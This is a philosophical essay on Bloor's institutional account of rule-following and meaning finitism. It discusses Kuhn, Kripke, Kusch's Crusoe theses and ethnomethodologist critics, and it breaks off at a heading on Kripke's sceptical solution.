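Words like "pendulum" are harder for the institutional model to explain than words like "coin". Metal discs are coins only as long as people think of them as coins, whereas the weights in clocks would go on swinging even if everyone stopped thinking about pendulums. Someone who says "pendulum" therefore seems to be talking about the weight, not about what other people say.

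Bloor's solution is to separate the object from the standard for describing it. The stone and its motion are independent of us, but speakers uphold the standard by correcting one another. A teacher who rejects the motionless lamp relies on what other competent speakers would say, and they rely on one another in the same way. The standard is therefore self-referential, like the status of a coin.

Bloor uses this to make sense of Kuhn's claim in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that before the new mechanics of Galileo's time there were no pendulums, only swinging stones. Kuhn also said that after a scientific revolution scientists work in a different world, although the world has not changed. On Bloor's reading, nature stays the same and the scientists' institutions change. People had always been able to watch a stone swing on a string, but now they gave it a new status and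 did new things with it, such as measuring it, calculating its motion and using it to understand how other bodies fall.

The standards became more demanding as well. A child can recognise a pendulum by looking, but a physicist also has to know how to treat one mathematically. For a small weight on a thread one metre long, the simple textbook formula gives 2.01 seconds for a full back-and-forth swing. A physicist who releases the weight at thirty degrees from the vertical will measure about 2.04 seconds. The formula assumes very small swings, a weightless thread and no friction, conditions that no real pendulum meets exactly. Physicists learn which discrepancies to expect and how to allow for them. This shared knowledge does not let them choose the measured time, but Bloor counts it as part of the modern standard for applying the word "pendulum".

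### What counts as reasonable agreement?

The same mechanism operates when scientists compare theories with facts. In a textbook table that Kuhn discusses, the measurements miss the predictions by up to 0.007. Kuhn looked outside the table for a criterion of reasonable agreement that scientists could apply consistently, and found none. He concluded that the only possible criterion was that the numbers appear, together with the theory, in a text the profession accepts. This brought him "full circle", because he had gone to the table to learn how close the numbers must be to count as reasonable agreement.

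Bloor thinks Kuhn discovered self-reference without having a name for it. Students are right to call the gaps between a table's two columns reasonable because authoritative physicists call them reasonable, and the physicists make them reasonable by doing so. A table with identical columns could not teach this standard, because it would not show how much disagreement to tolerate. Kuhn observed that when the numbers in a student's laboratory report agree too well, people usually suspect the student of tampering with them.

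Kuhn's conclusion is too strong. Physicists also repeat a measurement to find out how much the results scatter. If the scatter is about 0.005, a gap of 0.007 is unremarkable. If it is 0.0005, the same gap is fourteen times the scatter and something is wrong, regardless of what is printed in the textbook. Physicists don't set the scatter by agreement, but they do have to decide how many times larger than the scatter a gap may be. By convention, particle physicists require a gap of five times the scatter before they announce a discovery, while researchers in many other fields accept about two. This threshold fits Bloor's model well, but "agreement with the facts" as a whole does not, because it also depends on the scatter.

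Bloor endorses Kuhn's remark that there are self-fulfilling prophecies in physical science, but the remark needs a similar correction. Kuhn's example was John Dalton's atomic theory. Before Dalton, chemists' measurements of the weights in which elements combine were inconsistent. Afterwards, chemists used the theory to adjust their instruments and techniques, and the results improved. Their belief in the theory helped to establish what counted as a good measurement, but it could not make hydrogen and oxygen combine in fixed proportions in the way that customers' expectations can make a bank fail.

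### What makes 1002 right?

The order "+2" has no physical object like the swinging stone at its centre, so it depends more on the institution. In his 2001 chapter, Bloor says that a rule exists in people's references to it. They cite it, describe someone's action as an instance of it, or call the action an attempt or a failure to follow it. Bloor calls these descriptions glosses and compares the rule to a currency in which people account for what they do.

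Glosses would be empty without regular behaviour to describe. Bloor imagines six people who are told to start at 0, follow "+2" and work separately. When they come back, most of them have written the same series, and they can agree that it is the same. They did not need to consult one another as they worked, because their training had given them the same dispositions. The institution of "+2" therefore consists of these dispositions together with the practice of naming, checking and correcting what people do. Without that practice, writing 1002 after 1000 would be a reflex, neither correct nor incorrect.

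This also explains how people can follow a rule blindly without merely acting in accord with it. Bloor borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A couple cannot get married without thinking that they are getting married, but they need not know the marriage laws. They need to know that the institution exists and that they are taking part in it. Likewise, a child may follow "+2" without being able to state the rule. She need only know the practice, have the right background, form suitable expectations and be responding to an exercise that is actually going on. She can meet these conditions out of habit.

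On this view, 1002 is right because the people who use "+2" treat it as the next step after 1000. They write it themselves, accept it from others, continue from it, and object to anything else, such as 1004, as a failure to follow the rule. The pupil's sense that he is going on in the same way does not count against their judgment, because by taking the order he joined their practice and became answerable to it. Nothing in the order or in the teacher's mind needs to have determined in advance that 1002 comes next.

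Nobody has witnessed most steps in the series. Perhaps nobody has ever followed "+2" from 73,518,406,112. Barnes's principle for such cases, which he calls "maximum cognitive laziness", is that people count what is routine as correct, other things being equal. Anyone trained in arithmetic would write 73,518,406,114, and nobody would see a reason to object.

But Barnes denies that a routine response is automatically correct. A straight stick in water looks bent to everybody, and everybody agrees to disregard this. Someone buying a diamond may recognise it immediately and still ask an expert. People could always question a routine response, so they accept it by letting it stand, even if this takes no effort. A consistent finitist must add that 73,518,406,114 does not count as the correct next step until people accept it. Many readers will find this hard to believe about arithmetic.

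In *Two concepts of attachment to rules*, Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2009) argue that Bloor confuses two kinds of necessity. They start from John Rawls's distinction between justifying an action within a practice and justifying the practice itself. A judge can justify a prison sentence by citing the law, but that does not answer a legislator who asks whether there should be prisons. Similarly, nobody has to use ordinary arithmetic, but within it 2 + 2 must be 4.

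Greiffenhagen and Sharrock criticize an example Bloor published in 1994, in which adding means turning a wheel with positions marked 0, 1, 2 and 3. Turning the wheel two places from 2 brings it back to 0, so 2 + 2 = 0. Bloor concluded that people have to decide what status to give this result. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock reply that the wheel has its own arithmetic, which happens to use the same signs, and that its results follow just as strictly as the ordinary ones. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock on a twelve-hour clock, but nobody thinks this is an exception to 10 + 4 = 14.

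Greiffenhagen and Sharrock are right that the wheel is a second practice and does not show that the answer in the first was ever open. The pupil's case is different, because he does not propose another arithmetic. Ordinary counting by twos does require 1002 after 1000, but he and the teacher disagree about exactly what it requires at this step. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock think much of the demand for a sociological explanation disappears once we describe the practice properly. Bloor can answer that a proper description has to mention what the participants accept and correct.

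### Roth's objection

The philosopher Paul Roth doubts that Bloor can say what an incorrect application of a rule would be. In *Mistakes*, Roth (2003) argues that a rule has to exclude something, so anyone who explains social life by rules must be able to say what would fail to fit them. He directs the argument at Bloor's 1983 book and a 1996 essay.

Bloor had seen the danger and called it the "problem of wide-open texture". Anything resembles anything else in some respect. A fish is like a submarine in shape, and a submarine is like a bus in carrying passengers. If speakers could keep changing the respect that mattered, "fish" would eventually cover buses, and no application of the word would be a mistake.

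Bloor relied partly on exemplars to prevent this, and said that their links to later cases are "tacitly present" in the way people use language. Roth objects that an exemplar has to be an exemplar *of* something. People need the concept already to know which of the exemplar's features matter, so the meaning Bloor wanted to explain by social practice is again something in their heads. Bloor also relied on an innate sense of similarity, but Roth asks why people would need society if they naturally group things in the same way. Saying "this is what we accept" also takes the practice for granted instead of explaining it.

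The objection also applies to the institutional account of "+2". On that account, a teacher who rejects 1004 after 1000 upholds the same rule as when rejecting 504 after 500. But by the finitist's own argument, past corrections are only a finite set of examples, which people could continue in more than one way. Bloor must therefore explain what makes the new correction an application of the old rule and not a change in it. If he answers that it is the same sort of correction as before, he assumes the sameness he set out to explain.

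Bloor can reply that the mismatch is between one person's response and other people's, not between a response and a meaning. Barnes argues that people can talk of mistakes only because their blind responses agree so widely. The teacher rejects 1004 because it seems wrong, without first comparing it with a definition of sameness. Other people react the same way, and biology and training explain why. The theorist may describe these reactions as similar without supposing that a grasp of similarity guided them.

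On this account, society still has a role in how people apply words. Barnes notes that between any two colours we can insert so many intermediate shades that nobody can tell one from the next. Someone who called a shade "red" whenever she could not distinguish it from the last red one would eventually call yellow things red. She would never see a difference between neighbouring shades that gave her a reason to stop, but other people would give her one by correcting her.

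One of Roth's own examples fits this reply. When his daughter was a toddler, she counted the objects in front of her correctly and then kept going, pointing to the same objects again. Roth recognised the mistake, though he says very few people could fully state the rules for counting. He didn't need a complete account of what counting excludes to correct her.

The word "correct" in that last sentence still poses a difficulty. A crowd can shout down a right answer, and a teacher can reject one through inattention. To distinguish correction from opposition, Bloor has to look at how people treat it, such as whether other teachers support it and whether the class goes on from 1002. If someone asks whether *those* reactions are correct, he can only point to more reactions of the same kind. This is unsurprising for money, since nobody expects a pound to keep its value if no one will take it, but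 it counts against his account of arithmetic. Roth is right that finitism cannot determine which applications are mistakes before anyone is disposed to reject them. Bloor thinks no theory could do so. But if he is right, it is hard to see what could make an application wrong for a person who had never had anyone to correct her.

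## Could someone who had never belonged to a community follow a rule?

Philosophers usually discuss this question using the example of Robinson Crusoe, the castaway in Daniel Defoe's 1719 novel. Kusch calls philosophers individualists if they think a person can follow rules without any community, and communitarians if they deny it. Both camps make claims about Crusoe, but they often imagine different versions of him.

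### Two ways of being alone

Defoe's Crusoe grew up in England and was an adult when he reached his island, so he took his English and his arithmetic with him. There is nothing strange about such a man following rules by himself. Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, remarks that he works out his income tax alone, and that after a shipwreck he would still know how to speak and count, at least for a time. What divides the camps is the case of someone who has had no human company since birth, whom philosophers call a born Crusoe. (The story has to ignore the question of who fed him.)

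Bloor therefore distinguishes physical from social isolation. A woman filling in her tax return at midnight is physically isolated, but she expects the tax office to check her figures and may worry about a fine. She is still connected to other people in what she thinks, feels and plans. A child raised by wolves would be isolated in both ways. Kusch finds Defoe's Crusoe harder to classify. By his count, Crusoe spends twenty-six years alone. One reader may regard that as a very long gap between meetings with other people, and another may think it too long to be a gap at all.

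In his 1997 book, Bloor accused individualists of confusing physical isolation with social isolation. According to Bloor, they argue that rules are not institutions because physically isolated people can follow rules. This does not follow, because a physically isolated person may still be taking part in an institution, as the woman with the tax return is. Bloor is right about the logic, but the better individualist arguments concern the born Crusoe, who takes part in no institution.

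### Six theses

Communitarians also disagree with one another about how much community a rule-follower needs. *Normativity and Community* sets out six theses, which Kusch developed from a shorter list by Colin McGinn. He names Malcolm, Kripke, Meredith Williams, Christopher Peacocke, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker among those who hold them.

| Thesis | When a person follows, or is able to follow, a rule | Who holds it |
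|---|---|---|
| A | Only if she now takes part in a group whose other members follow the very same rule | Bloor, Kusch |
| B | Only if she now takes part in a group whose other members follow some rule, though perhaps not this one | Kusch names nobody |
| C | Only if she has at some time taken part in a group whose other members followed this rule or another | Malcolm, Williams |
| D | If and only if members of an existing group judge parts of her behaviour to be like their own when they follow the same rule (she need not belong to the group) | Kripke |
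| E | If and only if we can imagine a community whose members follow the rule | Peacocke |
| F | If and only if members of an existing group judge aspects of her behaviour to be like aspects of their own when they follow some rule or other (she need not belong to the group) | Baker and Hacker |

Suppose Defoe's Crusoe makes it a rule to rest every tenth day. He can follow this rule according to C, because he once lived among people who followed rules, but not according to A, because nobody else rests every tenth day. Someone who had been alone since birth could not follow any rule according to A, B or C.

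Kusch treats F as the individualist position, but his wording does not fit Baker and Hacker well. In a passage Malcolm quotes, they write that whether a person is following a rule "does not depend on what others are or might be doing". For them, a group's judgement that Crusoe's behaviour resembles rule-following could be evidence that he is following a rule, but could not make it true. They do think a rule must be sharable, meaning that somebody else could in principle learn it. Malcolm replies that something is sharable only if there is something to share, and that a lifelong solitary's marks have no meaning independent of his making them, but this reply assumes what Baker and Hacker deny.

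Few people on either side of the debate accept Thesis E. Baker and Hacker objected that a merely conceivable community restricts nothing. For example, we can easily imagine a community in which everybody writes 1004 after 1000, so the pupil who does this would pass.

Kripke's thesis D also has critics on both sides. He thought that if we describe Crusoe as following rules, "we are taking him into our community" and applying our own tests to him. In his view, a person considered in isolation cannot follow a rule. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, finds it hard to see what this adds. Anyone who describes a desert island uses words a community taught her, but whether the island has a tree doesn't depend on what she or her community thinks. Blackburn sees no reason to treat Crusoe's rule-following differently. Kusch objects from the other direction that our tests include asking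 people to explain themselves, and nobody can ask Crusoe anything.

Kusch's objection may be too strict, because we can often tell that two people are playing chess by watching them through a window. Blackburn's objection is harder to answer, because if D specifies only when other people are entitled to *describe* Crusoe as following a rule, it leaves open whether he is following one.

### God's lone creature and the inventor of a rule

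McGinn asks us to imagine God creating a single rule-follower, alone for all time. If communitarians are right, nothing God does to this person can give her concepts until he creates somebody else. McGinn finds it incredible that the arrival of other people could make such a difference to her.

Kusch answers that communitarians think a lone rule-follower is impossible, so they cannot grant that God could make one. The arrival of other people could make someone a rule-follower without changing anything in his body or mind, just as a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby in another city. God has to create more people if following a rule is like being an uncle, but not if it is like having a heartbeat. The story restates this disagreement without showing which comparison is better. Malcolm admits that he feels the pull of McGinn's idea and has often seen it in students and colleagues,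 but a reader who feels it too learns only about her own inclinations.

Kusch says the same about another of McGinn's stories, in which the rest of the human race dies while you are asleep. McGinn thinks you could wake up still able to follow rules. Kusch seems too quick here, because Malcolm's thesis C also allows you to go on following rules, whereas on theses A and B you lose the ability overnight. The story therefore tests A and B as well as setting the two camps against each other.

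A defender of A might compare her to the banknotes in her purse, which also lost their status overnight without changing in any other way. But suppose she finds twenty tins of food in a deserted shop, counts thirty, and plans to eat one a day. She will run out ten days sooner than she expects. Most people would say she had miscounted, even though nobody was left to tell her so. This is some reason to prefer C to A.

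McGinn also argues that rules must have inventors, and that the inventor of a rule is the first to follow it. If nobody could follow a rule until others did, he says, no rule could start. Kusch replies with the example of rugby. Somebody may have invented its rules but could not have followed them alone, because following them means following them with other players.

The rugby example shows, as Kusch intends, that a person can invent a rule without following it, but it does not show that every rule is like the rules of rugby. Someone who invents a card game for one player, and plays it before telling anybody, seems to be following its rules. A communitarian who accepts C can agree, since the inventor grew up among people who played games. A communitarian who accepts A has to say that the inventor has only proposed some rules, which come into force when somebody else takes up the game. That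 position is consistent, but the rugby example gives us no reason to adopt it for a game that needs only one player.

### Can a person's past self correct her?

The communitarians' main argument starts from the contrast between what seems right to a person and what is right. Malcolm thinks only a community of speakers can provide the independent standard this contrast requires.

Blackburn doubts that company would help. He imagines an orchestra with no scores and no memory of how any piece should go. One player alone could not play a wrong note. When most of the others are playing a chord of C major, however, a player who comes in with C sharp is wrong by the standard of their harmony. If judgements worked in this way, a group could supply a standard that its members lacked individually. But Blackburn denies that they do. Daffodils are yellow, he says, regardless of what everybody else says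 about them. (McDowell makes the related charge that a community has only what seems right to itself to go by.)

Blackburn then compares a community with the successive moments of one person's life. A sceptic may ask what makes Anna on Tuesday faithful to the rule she adopted on Monday. He can equally ask what makes the baker faithful to the same rule as the fishmonger, since their agreement so far covers only a finite number of cases and fits more than one rule. The community's members may reply that they regard one another as following the same rule, provided they have agreed well enough. In that case, Blackburn says, Anna can regard her Monday and Tuesday selves in the same way. Paul Gerrans extended the idea by suggesting that a person can imagine what she would do in various circumstances and count each imagined self as a separate individual.

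*Normativity and Community* quotes Michael Esfeld's reply that when two people continue a series differently at the same time and place, each can object to the other, and they can put pressure on one another until they agree. A past self cannot object, so if on Tuesday Anna misremembers or reinterprets what she intended on Monday, her present inclination always wins. An imagined self is no better, because Anna is doing the imagining. Kusch adds that his family can browbeat him or surprise him with an argument he had not thought of, and that he cannot end the discussion when it suits him, whereas he does not know how he could browbeat his former selves.

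This exchange advances the dispute, because individualists have to accept the difference Esfeld has found between a community and a series of moments. They must now argue that the difference doesn't matter.

They could begin with cases in which Anna's present inclination does not settle which answer is right. Suppose she adds 47, 38 and 26 from the top and gets 111, then adds them from the bottom and gets 101. Preferring 101 will not make it the sum. Blackburn points out that a person may be disposed to withdraw an answer and substitute another, and that even a calculating machine can have dispositions of this kind. He does not think that dispositions explain what it is to be *faithful* to a rule, but they do let us distinguish the answer Anna first gives from the one she would keep after checking, even if she is alone.

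Esfeld could reply that other people taught Anna to expect the two results to agree. That is surely true and supports C, but it does not show that she needs those people now.

### Kusch's running rule

Kusch thinks she does. To show why, he returns to the rule he shares with his wife, that they go running in the morning. When they adopted it, they had not considered visits from relatives, illness, hangovers, early appointments or broadcasts of the Olympics from Australia. Each time something like this comes up, they have to decide whether the rule still requires them to run, and each decision adds to the rule's content. Kusch concludes that there is no sharp line between laying down a rule and applying it, since people settle what a rule requires by applying it.

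Suppose nobody else shares his rule. He wakes with a mild hangover and decides the rule does not cover such mornings. His decision settles what the rule requires, so he cannot have got it wrong, and he would also have been right if he had decided to run. Whatever seems right to him is right, and on Wittgenstein's view this means we cannot talk about "right" here. He can make a mistake only if somebody else may reject his decision.

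Kusch argues that following other rules with other people makes no difference. A runner's family might have a rule of going out to dinner on Sundays and correct one another about it. The runner can then be wrong about dinner, but nobody corrects him about running. Kusch therefore rejects B and C and requires other people who follow the same rule now.

The argument is persuasive for excuses such as hangovers. A man who is the only judge of his own excuses may accept a few more each month, until his rule is to run when he feels like it, without noticing the change. A wife who ran with him would notice. But the rule leaves much less to interpret on other mornings. If he forgets about it and sleeps until noon, he has made no decision about what the rule covers, and he may well regard the morning as a lapse.

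Kusch himself considers a harder case, the Rubik's cube, a puzzle that is solved when each of its six faces is a single colour. He imagines working on one alone, long after everyone else has moved on to other games. Each of the three faces he can see is a single colour, so the cube looks solved, but when he turns it round he finds mixed colours on the other side. He seems to have discovered a mistake without anybody's help.

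He denies it, because he still has to settle what he is trying to do. Does he want single colours or some pattern? Must he finish in under a hundred moves, or within a certain time? May he look up advice in a book?

These questions are fair, but most have no bearing on the mixed colours at the back. If he was trying to make every face a single colour, he has not done it yet, however many moves he allows himself. He could say he had wanted a pattern all along, but then he would be giving up his aim, and he would probably know it. A finitist may ask why this counts as giving up the aim rather than applying it once more. The same question arises for the married couple. When they agree that a hangover is an excuse, their agreement also settles the content of their rule, and nothing in its earlier uses made them decide that way.

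So Kusch has to rely on the point he shares with Esfeld, that a man's wife can disagree with him but his past self cannot. This shows that other people can catch mistakes that a person alone would miss, and perhaps that some rules have no definite content without other people. It doesn't show that a person alone cannot make mistakes.

Thesis A also has a consequence that few people will accept. Suppose the last speaker of a dying language is talking to herself, uses the word for "kettle" when she means the teapot, and corrects herself. If nobody else alive follows the rules of her language, A implies that she was not following them either and so had no mistake to correct, whereas C implies that she made a slip and corrected it. The phrase "the very same rule" raises another difficulty. If people settle the content of a rule by applying it, a finitist cannot assume that husband and wife had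 the same rule before they encountered their first hangover. He has to say that they treat their rules as the same, which makes A a thesis more about mutual recognition than about sameness.

### What could a born Crusoe do?

None of this helps the born Crusoe, who also fails the test of C. Individualists have described things he might do that they think would force us to say he is following a rule.

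In Baker and Hacker's example, Crusoe decorates the walls of his house with a repeating pattern of one dash and three dots, and he has a master copy of it. One day he notices that he has painted four dots in a row. He looks annoyed, rubs one out and checks the neighbouring marks against the master copy. Baker and Hacker say that his behaviour shows both that he is following a rule and what he counts as following it.

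Williams replies that we have only assumed that Crusoe is correcting a mistake. The rule may permit an occasional fourth dot, or he may have changed the rule or started a different game. His apparent annoyance might be rebellion against the master pattern. We see a correction because *we* would continue the pattern with three dots. From Crusoe's point of view, she says, he is simply reproducing a series of marks.

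This objection is less damaging than it appears, because the same alternative explanations are available in a classroom. No finite amount of behaviour could prove that a teacher who rubs out a pupil's fourth dot is correcting a mistake rather than changing the rule or starting a new game. If we can still recognise correction in the classroom, we should be able to recognise it on the island. The alternatives would also become far-fetched if Crusoe did the same thing a hundred times over twenty years.

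Malcolm instead locates the difference between classroom and island in instruction and correction, which he thinks turn a regular habit into a rule. He draws on an example of Wittgenstein's. If one chimpanzee scratched a simple figure in the earth and a second scratched the same figure several times in a row, we would not say that the first had given a rule and the second was following it. But Wittgenstein thought we would say so if we had watched one teach the other, with imitation, failed attempts, rewards and punishments, until the trained animal could continue figures it had never seen before. The example shows that instruction and correction are enough for us to speak of rules, but Malcolm and the individualists disagree about whether they are necessary.

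In another story, which Blackburn credits to Michael Dummett, a Rubik's cube washes up on the island and the born Crusoe learns to solve it. He can do it whenever he wants, so he is not succeeding by luck. Perhaps he has drawn some rough diagrams and cannot solve it without them. Blackburn finds it natural to say that Crusoe follows principles, and would do so whatever anyone else thought.

*Normativity and Community* quotes Norman Lillegard's answer that this Crusoe would have no idea that the cube had a solution. He might enjoy making each face a single colour, or find it useful, but nothing would make that arrangement the correct one. Kusch compares him to ants that leave scent trails to find their way back to food. The trails guide the ants as the diagrams guide Crusoe, but we do not think that ants have a notion of correctness.

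Lillegard is right that failing to get what one wants is different from breaking a rule. Someone who jumps for a high shelf and misses it has failed, but she hasn't done anything incorrect. The wall pattern is therefore a better example for individualists than the cube, because the Crusoe in that example has a model in front of him and compares his work with it.

### Correct by whose lights?

The remaining question is what the comparison means to Crusoe. Bloor requires "correct" and "incorrect" to be actors' categories, meaning ideas that rule-followers apply to themselves or one another, and not only descriptions that an observer finds convenient. He used this requirement against Ruth Millikan, who had tried to explain norms by biological function. She argued that evolutionary history determines what an organ or action is for, and so what it ought to do.

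Bloor thinks that a norm exists only where the people subject to it are aware of it. A biologist may say that a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a small black pellet, because the reflex evolved for catching flies. On Bloor's view the frog has violated no norm, because it has no idea that it ought to be catching flies and can't hold itself to its ancestors' history.

The demand that a rule-follower have the ideas of correct and incorrect follows naturally from the difference between the Londoner who follows the escalator rule and the tourist who merely acts in accord with it. Applied strictly, it may exclude very young children, who respond to correction before they have much idea of being wrong. More importantly for the dispute, the demand does not mention a community, and Bloor allows that people may apply these ideas to themselves. To exclude the born Crusoe, he must add that nobody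 could get the ideas without other people.

Kusch supports this addition by pointing out that we get them from teaching, and from justifying ourselves to others and negotiating with them. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, gives a fuller account of how this might happen. Even a simple animal can become sensitive to the members of a class, such as ripe fruit. People who act together can also become aware of the class as something they have in common. Because they teach and learn from one another, they can recognise that if two of them sort the same fruit differently, at least one is wrong. People could very plausibly have first learned what a mistake is from such disagreements. But even if our species learned it this way, some other creature might learn it differently.

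Grant Gillett tried to describe someone who had never belonged to a community. His Robinson junior grows up alone and stores dried fruit in pots he has dyed red. Then something changes in his brain and he no longer sees red properly, so he thinks he has finished the fruit, but later finds that he has not. When he bleeds an animal, its blood looks the wrong colour too, and he may realise that the change is in him. Gillett concludes that Robinson junior can discover by himself that what seems right is not right.

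Kusch replies that disappointment at not finding fruit is not yet an understanding of correctness. He adds that anybody who could work out from the blood that his own eyes were at fault must already have the concept of correctness, so he cannot be acquiring it from the experience. The first reply is fair. The second weakens Kusch's own case, because Robinson junior has been alone since birth. If he already has the concept, he got it without other people, and C is false. Kusch needs to show that someone with this upbringing could never reason this way.

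This is largely a question about how minds develop, and there is little evidence from people who grew up alone. Kusch quotes Leslie Stevenson, who thinks the existing evidence shows that it is psychologically impossible for a "born Crusoe", someone isolated from birth, to be articulate. Stevenson also asks why our concepts should contain guidance for cases that nobody has ever met. Kusch has some sympathy with this. He hopes to show that individualists interpret their stories implausibly and that the social nature of rule-following is central to how we think about language and norms, though he does not expect rule-following to be social by definition.

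Stevenson's remark is very close to meaning finitism. "Following a rule" is a term with a finite number of accepted uses, and nobody has yet had to apply it to a born Crusoe. Like ordinary rule-followers, he would compare his work with a model, but unlike them he would never have answered to anyone. Bloor held that before 1812 there was no answer to whether a hollow cube was a polyhedron. By the same reasoning, there is no answer yet to whether a born Crusoe can follow a rule, and if sailors found one painting dashes and dots on his wall, they would have to decide whether to call that following a rule.

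## Does the theory answer the sceptic about rules, and is it Wittgenstein's?

People who argue about Crusoe usually assume that something has to connect a rule with its next application, and they ask whether that connection must involve other people. Two groups of Wittgenstein's readers reject Bloor's account of the connection. One group thinks no connection is needed, because anybody who understands "+2" already knows that 1002 comes after 1000. The other agrees with Kripke that no fact, social or mental, could make the connection. *Wittgenstein et l'institution du langage* (1990) describes a similar division. On the first reading, Wittgenstein leaves the sceptical paradox intact and tries to explain how our common-sense views about language can survive it. On the second, people's linguistic practices show directly what their words mean, which leaves no room for doubt.

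Bloor needs an answer to both groups. He also presented his theory as a reading of Wittgenstein, and he could be wrong about Wittgenstein even if the theory is right.

### Is there a gap between "+2" and 1002?

The sociologist Michael Lynch challenged Bloor in "Extending Wittgenstein", a chapter in Andrew Pickering's 1992 collection *Science as Practice and Culture*. The collection also includes Bloor's reply, "Left and Right Wittgensteinians", and Lynch's answer to it. Lynch is an ethnomethodologist. Ethnomethodologists follow the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel in studying how people make their everyday activities orderly and recognisable to one another.

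Lynch drew on Baker and Hacker, who hold that a rule and its applications are internally related, meaning that they could not be what they are without that relation. A cup and the table it stands on are externally related, since the cup would still be the same cup if someone moved it to a shelf. But 4 is internally related to 3 as the greater number, because a number that was not greater than 3 would not be 4. Baker and Hacker think that "+2" is also internally related to the step from 1000 to 1002. An order that did not require 1002 after 1000 would be a different order, even if people wrote it with the same signs.

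Bloor pictures a teacher and a pupil who share an order and some examples, and he asks what takes the teacher from these to 1002. On the internal-relation view, a person who does not know that 1002 comes next has not yet grasped the order. Knowing the step is part of grasping the rule, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor, so nothing further is needed to join the two. Sociologists can still find out why schools teach counting by twos, or why a particular child never learned it, but Lynch denies that there is also a gap between the rule and its application for them to fill.

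The written sign "+2" is only part of what people have when they have the rule. They also count socks in pairs, number the houses on one side of a street and catch each other's mistakes, and somebody who sees the sign during these activities is rarely in doubt about what it requires. There probably seems to be a gap between the rule and its application because we look at the sign alone and notice, correctly, that ink on paper does not compel anyone to do anything.

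Bloor replied that the internal relation is itself a product of social practice. The pupil's case helps to show why Bloor might think so. The pupil can accept everything Baker and Hacker say. He will agree that a rule and its applications are internally related, and add that an order which did not require *1004* after 1000 would not be "+2". Neither he nor the teacher can tell from the general doctrine which steps are internal to this order. For Bloor, people settle that by training and correcting one another, and once they have settled it firmly, they no longer see the connection as something they made.

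For example, in the nineteenth century many mathematicians counted 1 as a prime number. Today a student who does so shows that she has not learned what "prime" means. The exclusion of 1 has become internal to the concept because mathematicians found it convenient and taught it to their students. Baker and Hacker could answer that the mathematicians replaced one concept with another, and that each concept was internally related to its own applications all along. That description is possible, but a finitist will point out that people also have to judge whether a change in use amounts to a new concept.

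Baker and Hacker are at least right that a sociologist cannot treat a rule and its correct application as separate things and then look for a social cause that links them. Researchers can identify smokers without knowing who has cancer, so they can ask whether smoking causes it. But nobody can identify the people who understand "+2" without looking at how they continue the series.

Bloor's reply gives good grounds for thinking that internal relations depend on practices, but Lynch need not deny that. In chess, the piece that became the bishop once moved exactly two squares diagonally, and European players adopted the modern long move in the late fifteenth century. A historian can explain why they did. But if a beginner asks why her opponent's bishop may cross the whole board, she needs to hear the rule, and the history would be an odd answer. Bloor has to maintain that what players accept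 also makes this particular move correct, and he needs a further argument for that, because the origin of the rule does not establish it.

Lynch also criticises a wider project. In *Wittgenstein, rules, and epistemology's topics* (1994), he describes sociologists of knowledge as trying to turn the traditional concerns of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, into topics for empirical research. He mentions Bloor's claim, adapted from Wittgenstein, that the sociology of knowledge is heir to what used to be called philosophy. On the internal-relation view, if philosophers were confused when they asked what connects a rule to its applications, sociologists who take over the question will also take over the confusion.

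### Are rules summaries of past cases?

Other ethnomethodologists located the confusion in the way finitists describe learning. In *Do the right thing!*, Sharrock and Button (1999) discuss the puzzle of how a learner can extend a rule beyond the examples in her lessons. They call it malformed and trace it to misconceptions about how understanding a rule relates to applying it.

Suppose a child recites "2, 4, 6, 8" and then stops because nobody has told her what comes next. Her teacher would say that she has learned the words by heart, not that she understands counting by twos but has trouble extending it. Being able to go on is part of what we mean by understanding, so going beyond the examples is not a separate task that comes afterwards. A finitist can accept this and still ask what makes one way of going on the right one, since Wittgenstein's pupil goes on without hesitation and gets it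 wrong. The finitist's question then no longer depends on the idea that learners get stuck when their examples run out.

Greiffenhagen and Sharrock's more specific diagnosis uses Rawls's distinction between two conceptions of rules. On the summary conception, a rule records what people have found in similar cases. A recipe for roasting a chicken is a rule of this kind, since cooks were roasting chickens before anyone wrote it down, and a cook who ignores it may still succeed in roasting one. On the practice conception, the rule comes first and makes the action possible. Without the game of baseball, people could still run, throw a ball or slide along the ground, but nobody could steal a base. Chess has both kinds, since its rules define what a move is, while advice about openings sums up what has worked well.

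Greiffenhagen and Sharrock think Bloor treats arithmetic as a set of summaries. In his number wheel example, somebody concludes from counting apples and cows that 2 + 2 = 4, then finds a case that seems to contradict this. That would be a sensible way to test a recipe, but not a sum. If a woman puts two apples in an empty bowl, adds two more and then counts five, she does not doubt the sum. She counts again, or wonders who put in the extra apple. She uses "2 + 2 = 4" to judge whether the counting went well, so the count cannot be evidence against it. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock compare the sum to the standard metre, the bar in Paris that once defined the unit. No one found out by measurement that the bar was a metre long, because being a metre long meant matching the bar. In the same way, they say, a person who recites "2, 4, 6, 8, 13" is not counting by twos, whatever she intended.

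They also doubt that ordinary people need to be freed from an illusion about arithmetic. Bloor suggested in 1973 that the feeling that a calculation follows its own course might be like an ideology that supports a monarchy. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock expect that most people who see the number wheel will be mildly amused and carry on as before. Someone who sees "7 + 8 =" on a blackboard writes 15 because one system of arithmetic is the default in our society. She need not believe that nature or logic rules out other systems. By contrast, if she saw a player put down the queen of spades, she would have to ask what game it was before she could say what to play next.

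This is a fair criticism of the number wheel, but not of finitism as a whole. On Rawls's summary conception, people can recognise two cases as the same sort before they have any rule about them. Finitists deny this, and Bloor uses the hollow cube as his example. Bloor's account of institutions also fits the practice conception, since paying with a coin requires the institution of money, just as stealing a base requires the game of baseball.

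The real disagreement is about what happens inside a practice. Rawls wrote that a person who asks whether the rule of a practice correctly applies to his case shows that he has not understood his situation. That is true of most moves in a game, but not all. In 1983 umpires called the baseball player George Brett out after he had apparently hit a home run, because sticky pine tar covered too much of his bat. Four days later the league president reversed the decision. Everybody involved understood baseball, and both sides appealed to its rules. A finitist would say that people also make judgements in easy cases without noticing, and that hard cases like this one make the judgement visible. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock could answer that needing judgement in a hard case does not show that easy cases need it too. Arithmetic supports their answer, because it is very hard to think of a sum that has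 divided competent adults the way Brett's bat did.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

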